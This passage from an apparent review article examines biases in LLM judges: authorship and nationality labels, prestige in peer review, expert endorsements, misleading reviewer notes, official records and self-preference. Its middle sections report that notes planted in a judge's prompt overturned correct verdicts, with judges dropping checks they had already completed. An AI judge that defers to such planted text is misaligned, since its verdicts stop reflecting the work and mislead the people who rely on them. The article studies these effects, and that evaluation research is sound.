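The last column shows the same kind of net shift as the first table, so the numbers are comparable. Without labels, people slightly preferred GPT-4's versions and the 13 models had no preference. True labels lowered the preference for GPT-4's texts by 7.5 points among people and 19.6 points among models. Each of the 13 models showed a larger effect than the people did as a group, so the bias was not limited to a few models. In the second study, the effect for individual pairings of judge and writer ranged from 6.7 points in favour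 of the AI label to 70 points in favour of the human one.

These labels had an obvious flaw, because only the human one named a famous author. It read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)", and the other read "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Haverals and Martin repeated the test on models with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and again with "written by a human" against "written by an award-winning AI". The bias stayed about as large both times. They did not repeat the test on people, so their finding that models are 2.5 times as biased as people holds only for the original labels. More than two-thirds of the people had never heard of the book, so Queneau's name can't have meant much to them.

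### Scores on a scale

Effects look much smaller when judges score one text at a time. *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 150 health questions, each with one answer by a health professional and one by GPT-4o. Each answer appeared as "Human Authored" or "AI-Generated", regardless of its real source. Forty people without medical training rated their trust in a selection of the answers on a five-point scale, averaging 3.80 under the human label and 3.67 under the AI label. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, also gave higher average ratings under the human label, and most of the differences were statistically significant.

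The raters actually preferred GPT-4o's answers, giving them an average of 3.85 compared with 3.62 for the professionals' answers. All the models preferred GPT-4o's answers too. The paper says the true source affected people less than the label did, but by these averages its effect was nearly twice as large.

In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (*Science Advances*, 2025), Germani and Spitale had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement, from 0 to 100%, under ten descriptions of the source. The detailed figures here come from the preprint.

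Attributing a statement to an LLM, compared with giving no label, lowered agreement on a 100-point scale by 0.85 points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek and 0.34 for Grok. Attributing it to "a person" also lowered agreement slightly for these three models, so the two labels differed by even less. For o3-mini, both labels raised agreement by about 0.6 points. In the university's press release, *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed* (AlphaGalileo), Spitale interprets the result as "a built-in distrust of machine-generated content". That is a strong description of differences smaller than one point. Each average covers thousands of statements, so even a trivial difference is statistically significant.

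The direction of the effect differs among the newest judges. Popov compared filenames containing "ChatGPT", "Claude" or "Gemini" with filenames containing his name or no name. With the AI names, the average score on a ten-point scale was 0.09 lower from GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 lower from Gemini 4 Argon, but 0.12 higher from Claude Sonnet 5.5. These product names have their own reputations, so they may affect scores differently from the label "AI".

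Scores for individual documents changed much more. Changing the filename of one of Popov's four documents moved Sonnet's average score for it by as much as 0.85 points. The best and worst of the four were only 1.9 points apart.

Verdicts also depend on how much of the work a label assigns to AI. In the experiment by Leysen and colleagues on AI-use statements in conference papers, none of the six AI reviewers rated papers significantly lower for AI help with writing, coding or research than for no AI use. Three gave significantly lower ratings when the statement said an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, and all six gave lower average ratings when it said AI had done everything. A judge that marks down "AI-generated" work may therefore not mark down "AI-assisted" work, so an audit of one label doesn't show how the judge treats the other.

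### When a label changes the question

Nationality had far more effect than whether the author was human or machine. All four models agreed less with statements that Germani and Spitale attributed to "a person from China". DeepSeek, the only Chinese model of the four, had the largest average drop, 6.2 points over all topics. On three international topics (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza), its agreement fell by 24 points and Grok's by 14.

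Some verdicts reversed completely, which the averages don't show. DeepSeek gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support Beijing's position. Similarly, Grok gave a statement in favour of universal public healthcare 95% under "a person" and 0% under "a person from the USA", on the grounds that the statement didn't fit the American system.

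Germani and Spitale argue that this happens because the models assume individuals share their government's position and judge the statement from that position, not because of hostility to Chinese people. The results support this explanation, since general hostility would have lowered agreement on every topic. The anti-Chinese effect was strong on Taiwan, Ukraine and media freedom, where Beijing's views are well known, but did not appear on environmental topics. On Gaza, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese people and slightly less with those attributed to Americans.

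If this explanation is right, the label led the judge to assess whether a claim was typical of its supposed author, when it had been asked whether it agreed with the claim. This would still be an error, and a serious one for anyone who uses a model to moderate political posts, but a clearer rubric might fix it more easily than it would fix a bias against the author. The explanation doesn't apply well to stories, because knowing that the author is human doesn't make a particular short story more or less expected.

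### What the written reasons leave out

No justification in *The Silent Judge* mentions a label. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, four of the six judges never mention the source labels, Gemma mentions them in at most 1.5% of its justifications for verdicts on stories, and Qwen in at most 2%. Gemma mentioned date labels in 46% of its justifications for verdicts on explanations, so the short format doesn't prevent judges from mentioning labels.

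The prompt partly accounts for the silence. It requires the judge to choose before giving a reason, so the reason can't have contributed to the choice. For explanations, it also instructs the judge to consider correctness and clarity, which gives it acceptable terms for defending either answer.

Haverals and Martin show that such defences can change with the label. One of their styles is Cockney, the working-class speech of London. With true labels, models chose GPT-4's Cockney version in 9 of 39 runs, and Mistral Medium 3 dismissed it as "standard English with occasional slang". With the labels reversed, models chose it in 35 of 39 runs, and Mistral called it "more natural and less forced".

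The second study contains 5,846 cases in which one model explained its choice between the same two texts under true and reversed labels. The choice changed in 32.5% of them. Together with the net shift of 25.8 points, this implies that about 29% of choices moved towards the human label and 3% away from it. Three LLMs then coded which text each argument favoured. The arguments switched sides on at least one criterion, such as following the rules of the style or having a natural voice, in 96% of cases where the choice changed and about 1% of cases where it stayed the same. Depending on the criterion, 85% to 97% of the switches favoured whichever text had the human label.

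The model writes the reason to support the choice, so the close match between them is expected and is weak evidence of how the label affected the decision. A specific and sensible justification is not evidence of an unbiased verdict, because the same model can write an equally sensible one for the opposite verdict.

### Attention and uncertainty inside the judge

Sun and colleagues looked for traces of the label in the judge's internal calculations and compared them with people's eye movements. Participants looked more often at the label when the answer was labelled as human-written, and more often at the answer itself when it was labelled as AI-written. This fits the idea that people feel reassured by a human label and check the answer when they see an AI label. But people may also read an answer more carefully because they already distrust it, in which case their gaze is a result of their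 judgement rather than a cause.

For models, the nearest equivalent is attention. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Attention weights determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it works out the next step. Sun and colleagues took the weights from the last layer of six open models at the moment of rating, and divided the total for each region by its length:

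density = attention on the region / number of tokens in the region

They then took the logarithm of the label's density divided by the answer's density. The result was positive for every model, so the label received more attention per token than the answer, and it was higher for human labels than for AI labels.

The measure compares attention per token. Suppose a five-token label receives 10% of the attention and a 200-token answer receives 60%. Attention per token is then 0.02 for the label and 0.003 for the answer, and the logarithm of their ratio is about 1.9. By this measure the label dominates, even though the answer received six times as much attention in total.

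In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the label with the meaningless placeholder "[TAG]", which received more attention than either real label. A model can evidently attend to a label without getting any information about the author from it, so attention doesn't measure how much the label affects trust. Also, by the last layer, the representation of one token may already contain information from many others, so attention to the answer can pass on the label's influence.

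The second internal measure was uncertainty. From the probabilities p(y) that a model gives to the five possible ratings, the researchers calculated the entropy:

E = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

The entropy E is zero when the model puts all its probability on one rating and highest when all five are equally likely. It was higher under AI labels, while the placeholder gave values close to those of the human label, so the meaning of "AI-Generated" seems to matter. But the higher entropy may only be a by-product of lower ratings. For example, if the AI label lowers the chance of a 4 from 90% to 70% and raises the chance of a 3 from 10% to 30%, the average rating drops from 3.9 to 3.7 and the entropy nearly doubles, from 0.33 to 0.61.

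The label swap shows that the label changed the rating, but the attention weights don't explain how. To find out, researchers would have to intervene inside the model, for example by replacing its internal representation of "AI-Generated" with that of "Human Authored" and checking whether the rating changes to match. Sun and colleagues accept that their internal measures are only correlates, and suggest removing or moving the label tokens as a next step.

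### Did models learn the bias from people?

Haverals and Martin think the labels do change verdicts, and propose two explanations. Training text may often place AI-written work next to criticism, so the words "AI-generated" make negative language more likely. Developers also train models on people's preferences between answers, which rewards deference to human judgement. Sun and colleagues more cautiously suggest something similar.

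The main evidence that the bias comes from training text is that people and models are biased in the same direction, on both literary style and health advice. Models from many companies share the bias, as one would expect if they learned it from the text they all train on. This explanation also needs no special assumptions, because models learn most of their other associations from training text.

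Imitation explains the details less well. If models simply imitated people, their bias would be about as large as people's, but it was 2.5 times as large. Models might exaggerate a stereotype that is more common in writing than in readers' behaviour, but that is an extra assumption. The labels also affected models most for the Cockney and "Abusive" styles, but people most for "Tactile" and "The rainbow". Only about 30 people judged each style under each set of labels, so some of this mismatch is probably due to chance.

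The theory has more trouble explaining the results for gender. Human writing is full of gender stereotypes, yet the judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits* had no consistent preference between male and female authors, so a prejudice in the training text doesn't necessarily appear in the verdicts. The most likely reason is that developers deliberately train models not to discriminate by gender and have had less cause to do the same for AI authorship. That would also help explain why o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 5.5 don't penalise AI labels when other models do. If so, the bias depends heavily on the later stages of training, and developers could remove it.

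None of these studies directly tests whether models learn the bias from people. One test would be to run the same label swap on a model before and after preference training. Any bias present before that training must come from the text the model learned from, and any increase afterwards must come from the later training. A stronger test would train two copies of a model, one on preferences from people who saw who wrote each answer and the other on preferences from people who didn't. Until someone does this, learning from people is the most plausible source of the bias, but how much comes from text and how much from preferences is guesswork.

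### Which tasks are most exposed?

Labels change verdicts most on creative writing. The best evidence is the first table, which compares stories and explanations using the same judges and labels. Four of the five judges moved at least five points further on stories than on explanations, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash barely differed. Comparisons across studies are weaker evidence. The studies with large effects made judges choose between two texts, while those with small effects asked for a score, and a small change in score can reverse a close choice. Popov's judges rated writing quality, which is subjective, yet their average scores moved by at most a fifth of a point. These judges are also much newer than those in the literary experiments, so either the scoring format or improvements in models could explain the small effect.

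Subjectivity may not be quite the right explanation. One of Queneau's exercises is a lipogram, a text that avoids the letter e. GPT-4's version broke the rule nine times, which anyone can verify by looking. Models chose it in 29% of runs under its true label and in 64% when it was labelled human. GPT-4o Mini praised it for leaving out the letter. People chose it less often under the false label, 18% of the time compared with 39% under the true one. Language models are poor at detecting individual letters because they process text in larger pieces, so these judges could barely check a rule that was objective for people.

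The coded justifications are consistent with this. Among arguments that a model used under both sets of labels, those about following the rules switched sides in 30% of cases, compared with 13% for originality and 9% for clarity. Originality is a subjective criterion, so its relative stability suggests that subjectivity doesn't explain the effect of labels. Labels may matter most when the judge can't easily check the work, which can happen with a hard proof or a long patch as well as with a poem.

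The kind of label matters too. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, GPT-4o and Llama 3 preferred texts labelled 2025 over texts labelled 1950 more strongly for explanations (by 30 and 37 points) than for stories (by 16 and 14 points). A date is a reasonable clue to whether a scientific explanation is current but a poor clue to whether a story is good. An audit on factual questions could therefore find little bias about authorship and still miss a large bias about another cue, such as the date.

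## Do prestige, rank and endorsements change verdicts?

Prestige, rank and endorsements all change verdicts, but by very different amounts. In one large audit, changing the author's listed university from a famous one to a little-known one lowered a paper's score by about 1%. In another experiment, one judge reversed more than a third of its correct verdicts when a short note claimed that an expert had already judged the work.

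### Prestige in peer review

Peer review of scientific papers is the best-studied case. Journals and conferences ask researchers to recommend whether to publish each submission, and some reviewers and organisers now use LLMs for part of this work. Reviewers can see who wrote the paper in single-blind review but not in double-blind review.

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on ten papers from the journal *PNAS*. They disguised the papers first, because the model could name who had written six of them. They then invented 40 authors, with names suggesting different genders and ethnic groups, and paired each with Harvard, Stanford and a little-known university near each, Bridgewater State University and California State University, Stanislaus. With each of five prompts, which asked it to act as an editor or specialist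 reviewer, the model assessed every combination of paper, name and university 50 times. It also assessed each paper 50 times per prompt with no author, which brought the total to 402,500 responses.

Revealing the author lowered the share of reviews recommending rejection by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the overall rejection rate of 6.7%. But the baseline was only the 500 specialist reviews with no author shown, where 1.7 points corresponds to eight or nine rejections. Revealing the author also raised quality scores by 1.0% to 1.3%.

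A little-known university lowered the editor's score by 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6% compared with a famous one. The editor's penalty appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences, and remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Rejections rose by half a point, but this effect was less certain, falling just inside the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.045).

The two effects on rejections come from the same regression. Together they imply that papers from little-known universities had a rejection rate about 1.2 points lower than anonymous ones. The model seems to have favoured papers with any author, and those from famous universities slightly more. An author line may simply make a manuscript look more complete, and the design has no placebo line to test this. The 1.7-point fall in rejections is therefore weaker evidence about prestige than the direct comparison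 between universities.

Gender made almost no difference on average, but prestige mattered more for women than for men. At little-known universities women received more rejections than men, and at famous ones they received fewer. Neither gap was significant after correction, but the 1.6-point difference between them was. The reviewer's quality scores showed the same pattern, with a difference of 0.6%.

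Howell and colleagues call the prestige effect a bias because they assigned universities independently of quality. The model could not have detected this, but its task was to judge the paper's quality, and the paper stayed the same when the university changed.

To look for a cause, the researchers had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, write CVs for the same invented authors. It gave tenure (a permanent post) far more often to authors at famous universities, although tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive ones. It also gave tenure to 55% of the men and 31% of the women, compared with 54% and 41% in national data. The CVs show strong assumptions about careers, but these don't necessarily carry over into verdicts, since the average gender gap in the reviews was tiny.

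These small effects could matter more in practice, because a 1% change in score would reverse more decisions among borderline submissions. All ten papers tested had already passed review at a leading journal, so few were near the point of rejection. But the results come from only one old model and ten papers.

### Why the penalty can exceed the bonus

Stating an institution's standing outright has a larger effect than naming it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, had Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 score 100 submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The sample included equal numbers of rejected papers and papers from each of three levels of acceptance. One extra sentence in the system prompt presented the paper as coming from a "world-leading lab" or a "lesser-known institution". These are the average changes on a scale from 0 to 10, relative to no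 such sentence:

| Judge | World-leading lab | Lesser-known institution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | +0.21 | −0.85 |
| GPT 5.1 | +0.29 | −0.59 |
| Average | +0.25 | −0.72 |

The penalty was almost three times the bonus on average, and twice the bonus for GPT 5.1. The paper describes it as more than four times the bonus, which is true only of Gemini.

One possible reason is that the judges already assumed a good lab when they saw no label. Suppose an unlabelled score is an average over the judge's guesses about the source, and p is the implied probability of a world-leading lab. The two shifts must then cancel out:

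p × 0.25 − (1 − p) × 0.72 = 0

This gives p ≈ 0.74. A judge that already considered a top lab this likely would gain little information from being told that the paper came from one, and much more from being told that it didn't. The assumption is plausible for polished papers in the style of a leading conference. But the calculation is only illustrative, because most labs are neither world-leading nor obscure.

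The wording may also be unbalanced. People rarely call an institution lesser-known except as a warning, while "world-leading" can sound like advertising. The paper also describes the labels inconsistently, with a figure caption that uses "flagship laboratory" and "small team". A neutral sentence such as "this paper comes from a university" would have shown how much of the penalty came from the unflattering description.

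The scale's maximum score could also limit the bonus, but this should affect rejected papers less than the best ones. Wang and colleagues found prestige effects at every level of quality, so this limit is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The other audit gives some support to the wording explanation. Howell and colleagues named a little-known university without comment, and the paper did no worse than an anonymous one. The two audits used different models and papers, so this comparison is only suggestive.

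### Do human reviewers do the same?

Human reviewers also favour prestige, at least in some settings. For *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) ran a controlled experiment at a conference on web search and data mining. Each of 500 papers went to two reviewers who could see who the authors were and two who couldn't. Those who could were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and from top universities and companies, according to *The present and future of peer review*. They also volunteered to review 22% fewer papers.

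That last finding points to a weakness in the design, because conferences use reviewers' bids to assign papers. If seeing the authors changes the bids, the two groups of reviewers for a paper may differ in more than whether they can see who wrote it. *The role of author identities in peer review* notes that other researchers have published concerns about the experiment's design and methods.

Later evidence is mixed. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* found that single-blind reviews favoured papers with more senior co-authors in a field experiment with 530 conference submissions. Single-blind and double-blind reviews agreed on only 40% of the top-rated submissions, but much of this disagreement was noise. A study of conference abstracts found, as its title says, *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*.

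People and models are therefore biased in the same direction, but nobody has established whose bias is stronger. Tomkins and colleagues measured recommendations on new submissions, while Howell and colleagues measured scores and recommendations on published papers. A fair comparison would give people and models the same manuscripts with the same randomly assigned authors, which Howell and colleagues call the natural next step.

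### From prestige to endorsement

A paper's venue (the journal or conference where it appeared) may influence language models more than any other sign of its standing. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, asked eight models to recommend one of ten computer-science papers in answer to a research question. The models saw each paper's title and abstract, along with its venue, citation count, and authors' universities and citation records.

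Swapping these details between high-status and low-status papers changed 39.2% of the recommendations. For the three most advanced models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, the figure was 22% to 27%. Some recommendations would probably have changed without the swap, because the models ran at their default settings, which leave some randomness in their choices. The direction of the changes is better evidence of bias. Papers in the highest tier received 52.1% of recommendations with their own details and 32.5% after the swap, which is close to their 30% share of the candidates.

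In a pilot with three small models, venue had the largest estimated weight of any detail, 0.35 out of a total of 1, and university had the smallest, 0.03. This is consistent with Howell and colleagues' result, because their model was given no other sign of status. When a model is told that a leading conference accepted a paper, the author's university adds little. Acceptance is itself an endorsement, because reviewers have read the work and approved it.

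Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (*Who Endorsed It?*, 2026) tested how much an endorser's rank matters. They gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in algebra (their test of scientific reasoning), law and medicine. The models answered each question once without an endorsement and eight times with one, such as "A Professor thinks the answer is B". Four endorsers of increasing rank each supported the right answer once and a wrong answer once. In medicine, they ranged from a first-year student to a board-certified physician. The highest rank was senior legal counsel in law and professor in algebra.

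The table gives one model's accuracy in each subject. The lowest-ranked endorsers are a first-year medical student, an undergraduate law student and a high-school student.

| Subject and model | No endorsement | Lowest rank, right answer | Highest rank, right answer | Lowest rank, wrong answer | Highest rank, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 54% | 42% | 92% | 52% | 19% |
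| Law, Gemma 3 (12B) | 46% | 74% | 98% | 31% | 6% |
| Algebra, Olmo 3.1 (32B) | 32% | 53% | 85% | 33% | 15% |

The highest-ranked endorser had by far the most influence in all three examples. Among the lower ranks, influence did not always rise with rank. Gemma 3, for instance, followed a law clerk slightly less than it followed a third-year law student. A wrong endorsement from a physician also made DeepSeek-R1 more confident, lowering the entropy of its answers by 0.26, whereas one from a first-year student raised it by 0.13.

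Some results can't be due to rank. The first-year student's endorsement of the right answer lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 13 points, although the paper's text describes this effect as near zero. In algebra, endorsements of wrong answers raised the accuracy of another model, Qwen 2.5, by 11 to 19 points. Apparently an extra line can change the answers whatever it contains, and the study had no placebo line to measure this effect. The comparison between ranks is more reliable because those prompts differ only in the endorser's title.

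Mammen and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, are no less susceptible. Their method can't establish this, because they read each answer directly from the probabilities of the options, which gave the models no chance to write out any working. The lack of working also explains why algebra, the most objective subject, produced the least stable answers. The models' accuracy in algebra was only 18% to 36%. With five options, many of those answers must have been guesses, and a model that would otherwise guess does better to follow a professor.

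Another experiment suggests that sounding like an expert may affect a model in a similar way to being called one. The researchers recorded a model's internal activity while it read correct answers written in the style of a professor or a high-school student, with no rank stated. Subtracting the average difference between the two styles from the model's activity made it less susceptible to misleading endorsements from people with impressive titles. An unsigned comment in a confident, technical style might therefore have some of the influence of one signed by an expert, but the experiment didn't test this directly.

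All these models were answering questions rather than grading work. The results still matter for judges, because a judge without a reference answer also has to work out the right answer, and the work it grades may come with an endorsement from a teacher, a doctor or a senior programmer.

### A note from an earlier reviewer

A judge that can check the work itself should need endorsements less. *Grounded but Not Immune*, from November 2026, tests this with judges that can run code, query databases and open files before deciding whether an AI agent completed its task. Each judge first evaluated the work three times, and the majority decision counted as its verdict. It then judged the same work three more times with a note added to its system prompt that contradicted this verdict. The note claimed that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and was confident that it met, or didn't meet,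 all the requirements. Automatic tests determined whether the agent had actually completed the task.

The misleading note overturned 38% of correct verdicts by Claude Opus 4.7, 28% by GPT-OSS-120B, 24% by Qwen3-235B and 11% by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without notes, Opus was the most accurate, at 76%. If every case it had judged correctly carried a misleading note, its accuracy would fall to 47%, the lowest of the four.

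The judges often had the evidence they needed. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge counted the new rows, checked their contents and concluded that the copy was complete. It then failed the agent anyway, writing that it would defer to the expert. A panel of three models, one of them Opus 4.7 itself, classified 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' overturned verdicts as cases where the judge reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it. The Claude judges also changed their verdicts more often when they investigated for longer. Difficult cases may take longer and also leave more room for doubt, so this doesn't show that investigating made the judges more suggestible.

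Deferring to an expert isn't always a mistake. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time and an expert 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the odds that the expert is right are

(0.95 × 0.25) / (0.05 × 0.75) = 19 to 3

or about 86%. A judge that knew only these figures should change its verdict. But 75% is an average over easy and hard cases, and a judge that has just counted all 200 records should be far more certain than that. The judges' error was to give an unsupported statement more weight than a decisive check.

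To find out which features of a note matter, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.6 failed attempts and a fixed list of possible errors. They measured a note's effect as the share of previously unmarked errors that the model marked after reading it. For example, if the model marked 2 of 12 errors without the note and 8 with it, the note added 6 of a possible 10, so its effect was 60%.

| Feature | Version of the note | Effect |
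|---|---|---|
| Framing | States that the errors are present | 65% |
| | States that an expert flagged them and they should be verified | 22% |
| Source | Domain expert | 80% |
| | Reviewer | 69% |
| | No source given | 62% |
| | Automated checker | 54% |
| | Earlier LLM judge | 38% |
| Certainty | "Definitely" | 62% |
| | "Likely" | 41% |
| | "Appearing to" | 35% |
| | "Possibly" | 22% |

A note has the most influence when it states a fact with certainty and comes from an expert. Mentioning an expert isn't enough, because a note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as a placebo of the same length. An unsigned claim still had an effect of 62%, so a claim can be persuasive without an expert. Attributing the claim to a machine made it less persuasive than leaving it unsigned. Similarly, many judges rate answers lower when they are labelled as AI-written. The LLM-judge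 note was also worded slightly differently from the others, so the 38% may not be due to the source alone.

These percentages measure influence rather than error. All the attempts had failed, so some of the added errors may have been real, and there was no answer key to check the list against. The test also used only one judge.

The effect of a note also depends on where it appears. The strongest note had an effect of 77% in the system prompt, 66% in a final user message and 43% in an assistant turn at the end of the agent's record. Repeating it across 25 assistant turns produced an effect of 42%, so repetition didn't make up for the weaker position. A plausible reason is that the judge treats the system prompt as instructions and the record as material to assess.

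Even a hesitant note can have some effect. In one version, the writer claimed no expertise, admitted to only skimming the work, and thought the agent might have left part of the task undone. On average across judges and tasks, notes like this overturned 11% of correct verdicts, compared with 31% for the confident expert. Some of the 11% is probably noise, because taking the majority verdict from three runs reduces random changes but does not eliminate them.

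### Severe and lenient notes

Severe notes usually overturn more correct verdicts than lenient notes do. The next table gives the share of correct verdicts that each kind of note overturned, averaged over the four judges' cases.

| Task | Severe note, correct pass becomes a fail | Lenient note, correct fail becomes a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Database changes | 61% | 34% |
| File organisation | 50% | 18% |
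| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Command-line tasks | 28% | 5% |
| Software repairs | 21% | 36% |

This is probably because an agent passes only if it meets every requirement. A severe note works if it makes the judge doubt that the agent met one of them, while a lenient note works only if the judge overlooks every fault it has found. In one case, a judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 21 files to new folders, then failed it because a few of the placements were "debatable". Judges also have many chances to find another weakness in a paper, which may contribute to the large penalty for lesser-known labs.

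Software repairs are the exception. The researchers suggest that the judges may have seen this well-known benchmark in training, and that the agents' own passing tests made it harder to argue that good work had failed. When the tests missed the real fault, passing them could also make a lenient note more convincing, so false approvals may be the greater danger for code.

### When the judge receives a record

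An official-looking record can act as an endorsement even if it contains no opinion. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked judges to check whether answers cited technical standards that were still in force. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the cited standard and a newer one. Most also received a line from a record of which standards had been replaced. The researchers then deleted half of the 48 replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated standards as "in force".

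The table shows how many of those 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Record called an unverified note | Warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

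Every judge caught fewer outdated citations with the record than with the documents alone. The result was similar when the researchers deleted a different random half of the replacements. The judges missed most of the errors even though "no replacement recorded" was true, so it didn't take a false statement to mislead them.

Lowering the record's standing restored most of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, but few for Gemma. The improvement was statistically significant for Gemini and GPT-5.5. Claude's was not significant after correction for multiple tests, because it had only eight catches to recover.

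Shah and colleagues measured how often the judges caught problems, not whether they read the documents, so the results don't show that the judges stopped reading when they had a record and started again when they had reason to distrust it. When the judges could report a conflict between the record and the documents, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 citations, so it had evidently noticed the problem in those cases. The other judges rarely or never used the option.

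Trusting the record also helped. With a complete record, the judges caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations. Even the incomplete record prevented false alarms about standards that a newer one had amended but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 such citations when it had only the documents, and none when it also had the incomplete record. When the researchers added the warning, the model flagged 8 again, although the record was correct about all of them. The warning seems to have made the model switch back to the documents instead of weighing them against the record.

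## Do judges favour their own work when it carries no label?

Some judges favour their own unlabelled work and others mark it down, but most of the apparent self-preference in the raw figures has other causes. A judge may choose its own answer because that answer is better, or because the judge can't tell which answer is better. The early experiments didn't rule out either explanation, so they couldn't isolate self-preference.

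### Recognition and preference

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that judges favour their own work because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles. They then showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person, both unlabelled, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which the model had written. All three models identified their own summaries more than half the time, with GPT-4 doing so in 73.5% of cases.

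The models also tended to prefer their own summaries. Nobody had rated the summaries' quality, but Panickssery and colleagues point out that when two models judged the same pairs, their average confidence in their own work added up to more than 100%. The total should be exactly 100% if both models judged only quality and were equally good at it, but it can exceed 100% without any bias. Suppose both models correctly prefer GPT-4's summaries, GPT-4 with 80% confidence and GPT-3.5 with 60%. GPT-3.5 then has 40% confidence in its own summaries, so the total is 120%.

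To test the role of recognition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, or trained them further, on summaries of 500 articles. Both models then recognised their own work more than 90% of the time. Versions that were better at recognising their own work also preferred it more strongly, and the relationship was roughly linear.

This suggests that recognition causes preference, but there are other possibilities. Training might have improved the models' summaries, making them both easier to identify and more deserving of preference. When the researchers checked, however, judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries. They also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the number of vowels in two texts, and these models' recognition and preference scores fell on the same line. That result fits another explanation, that training on any choice between two texts makes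 a model more confident. Recognition and preference were both measured by confidence, so they could rise together without one causing the other. Panickssery and colleagues found that recognition training made the models more confident, and they accept that the correlation doesn't prove their hypothesis.

A model can also appear to recognise its own text when it is only picking the text it prefers. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested between 13 and 21 models in several formats and found that models tend to claim the text they consider better. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study by Davidson and colleagues that similarly found models picking the answer they thought was best. A model that answers "which did you write?" by choosing the text it prefers will seem to favour text because it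 recognises it.

St. Amand and colleagues found that training a model to recognise its own answers could increase its preference for them on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests to chatbots. This supports part of the original hypothesis, but it doesn't show that judges without such training use recognition when they grade.

### Familiar wording

The rival explanation is that judges simply favour familiar wording. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested it with perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of n tokens,

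perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 4 means that the model's uncertainty about each token was, on average, the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. Models usually assign lower perplexity to their own text than to other text.

Wataoka and colleagues used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. When voters preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. Wataoka and colleagues treat this 52-point difference as the size of GPT-4's bias, but that is probably an overestimate. Voters chose GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, and individual votes are noisy, so some of GPT-4's losing answers may have been better, and a fair judge would have preferred those too.

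OpenAI doesn't provide the probabilities needed to calculate GPT-4's perplexity, so the test of the familiarity explanation used six older open models. Four of them favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. Those four also judged their own answers much like other models' answers with the same perplexity, so their preferences seemed to depend on familiarity rather than authorship.

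Newer evidence supports the first step of this account better than the second. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), each of five models made more certain predictions when reading its own text than when reading any other model's. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. But familiarity doesn't predict verdicts very well. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found a correlation of only −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and a judge's preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that self-preference was more closely related to recognition and answer length than to perplexity.

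Wording probably matters in some way, since Chae and colleagues found no overall self-preference when judges rated unlabelled sets of ready-made story elements instead of prose. Recognition and familiarity may not be fully separate causes, because a model could use low perplexity as a clue that it wrote the text.

### When the judge's own answer is better

Tasks with known answers make it possible to separate legitimate self-preference, where the judge's own answer really is better, from the harmful kind, in which the judge chooses its own wrong answer over a right one. Suppose a judge compares its answers to 100 maths problems with a rival's:

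| Who is right | Problems | Judge chooses its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the judge | 30 | 27 |
| Only the rival | 10 | 6 |
| Both | 40 | 20 |
| Neither | 20 | 10 |

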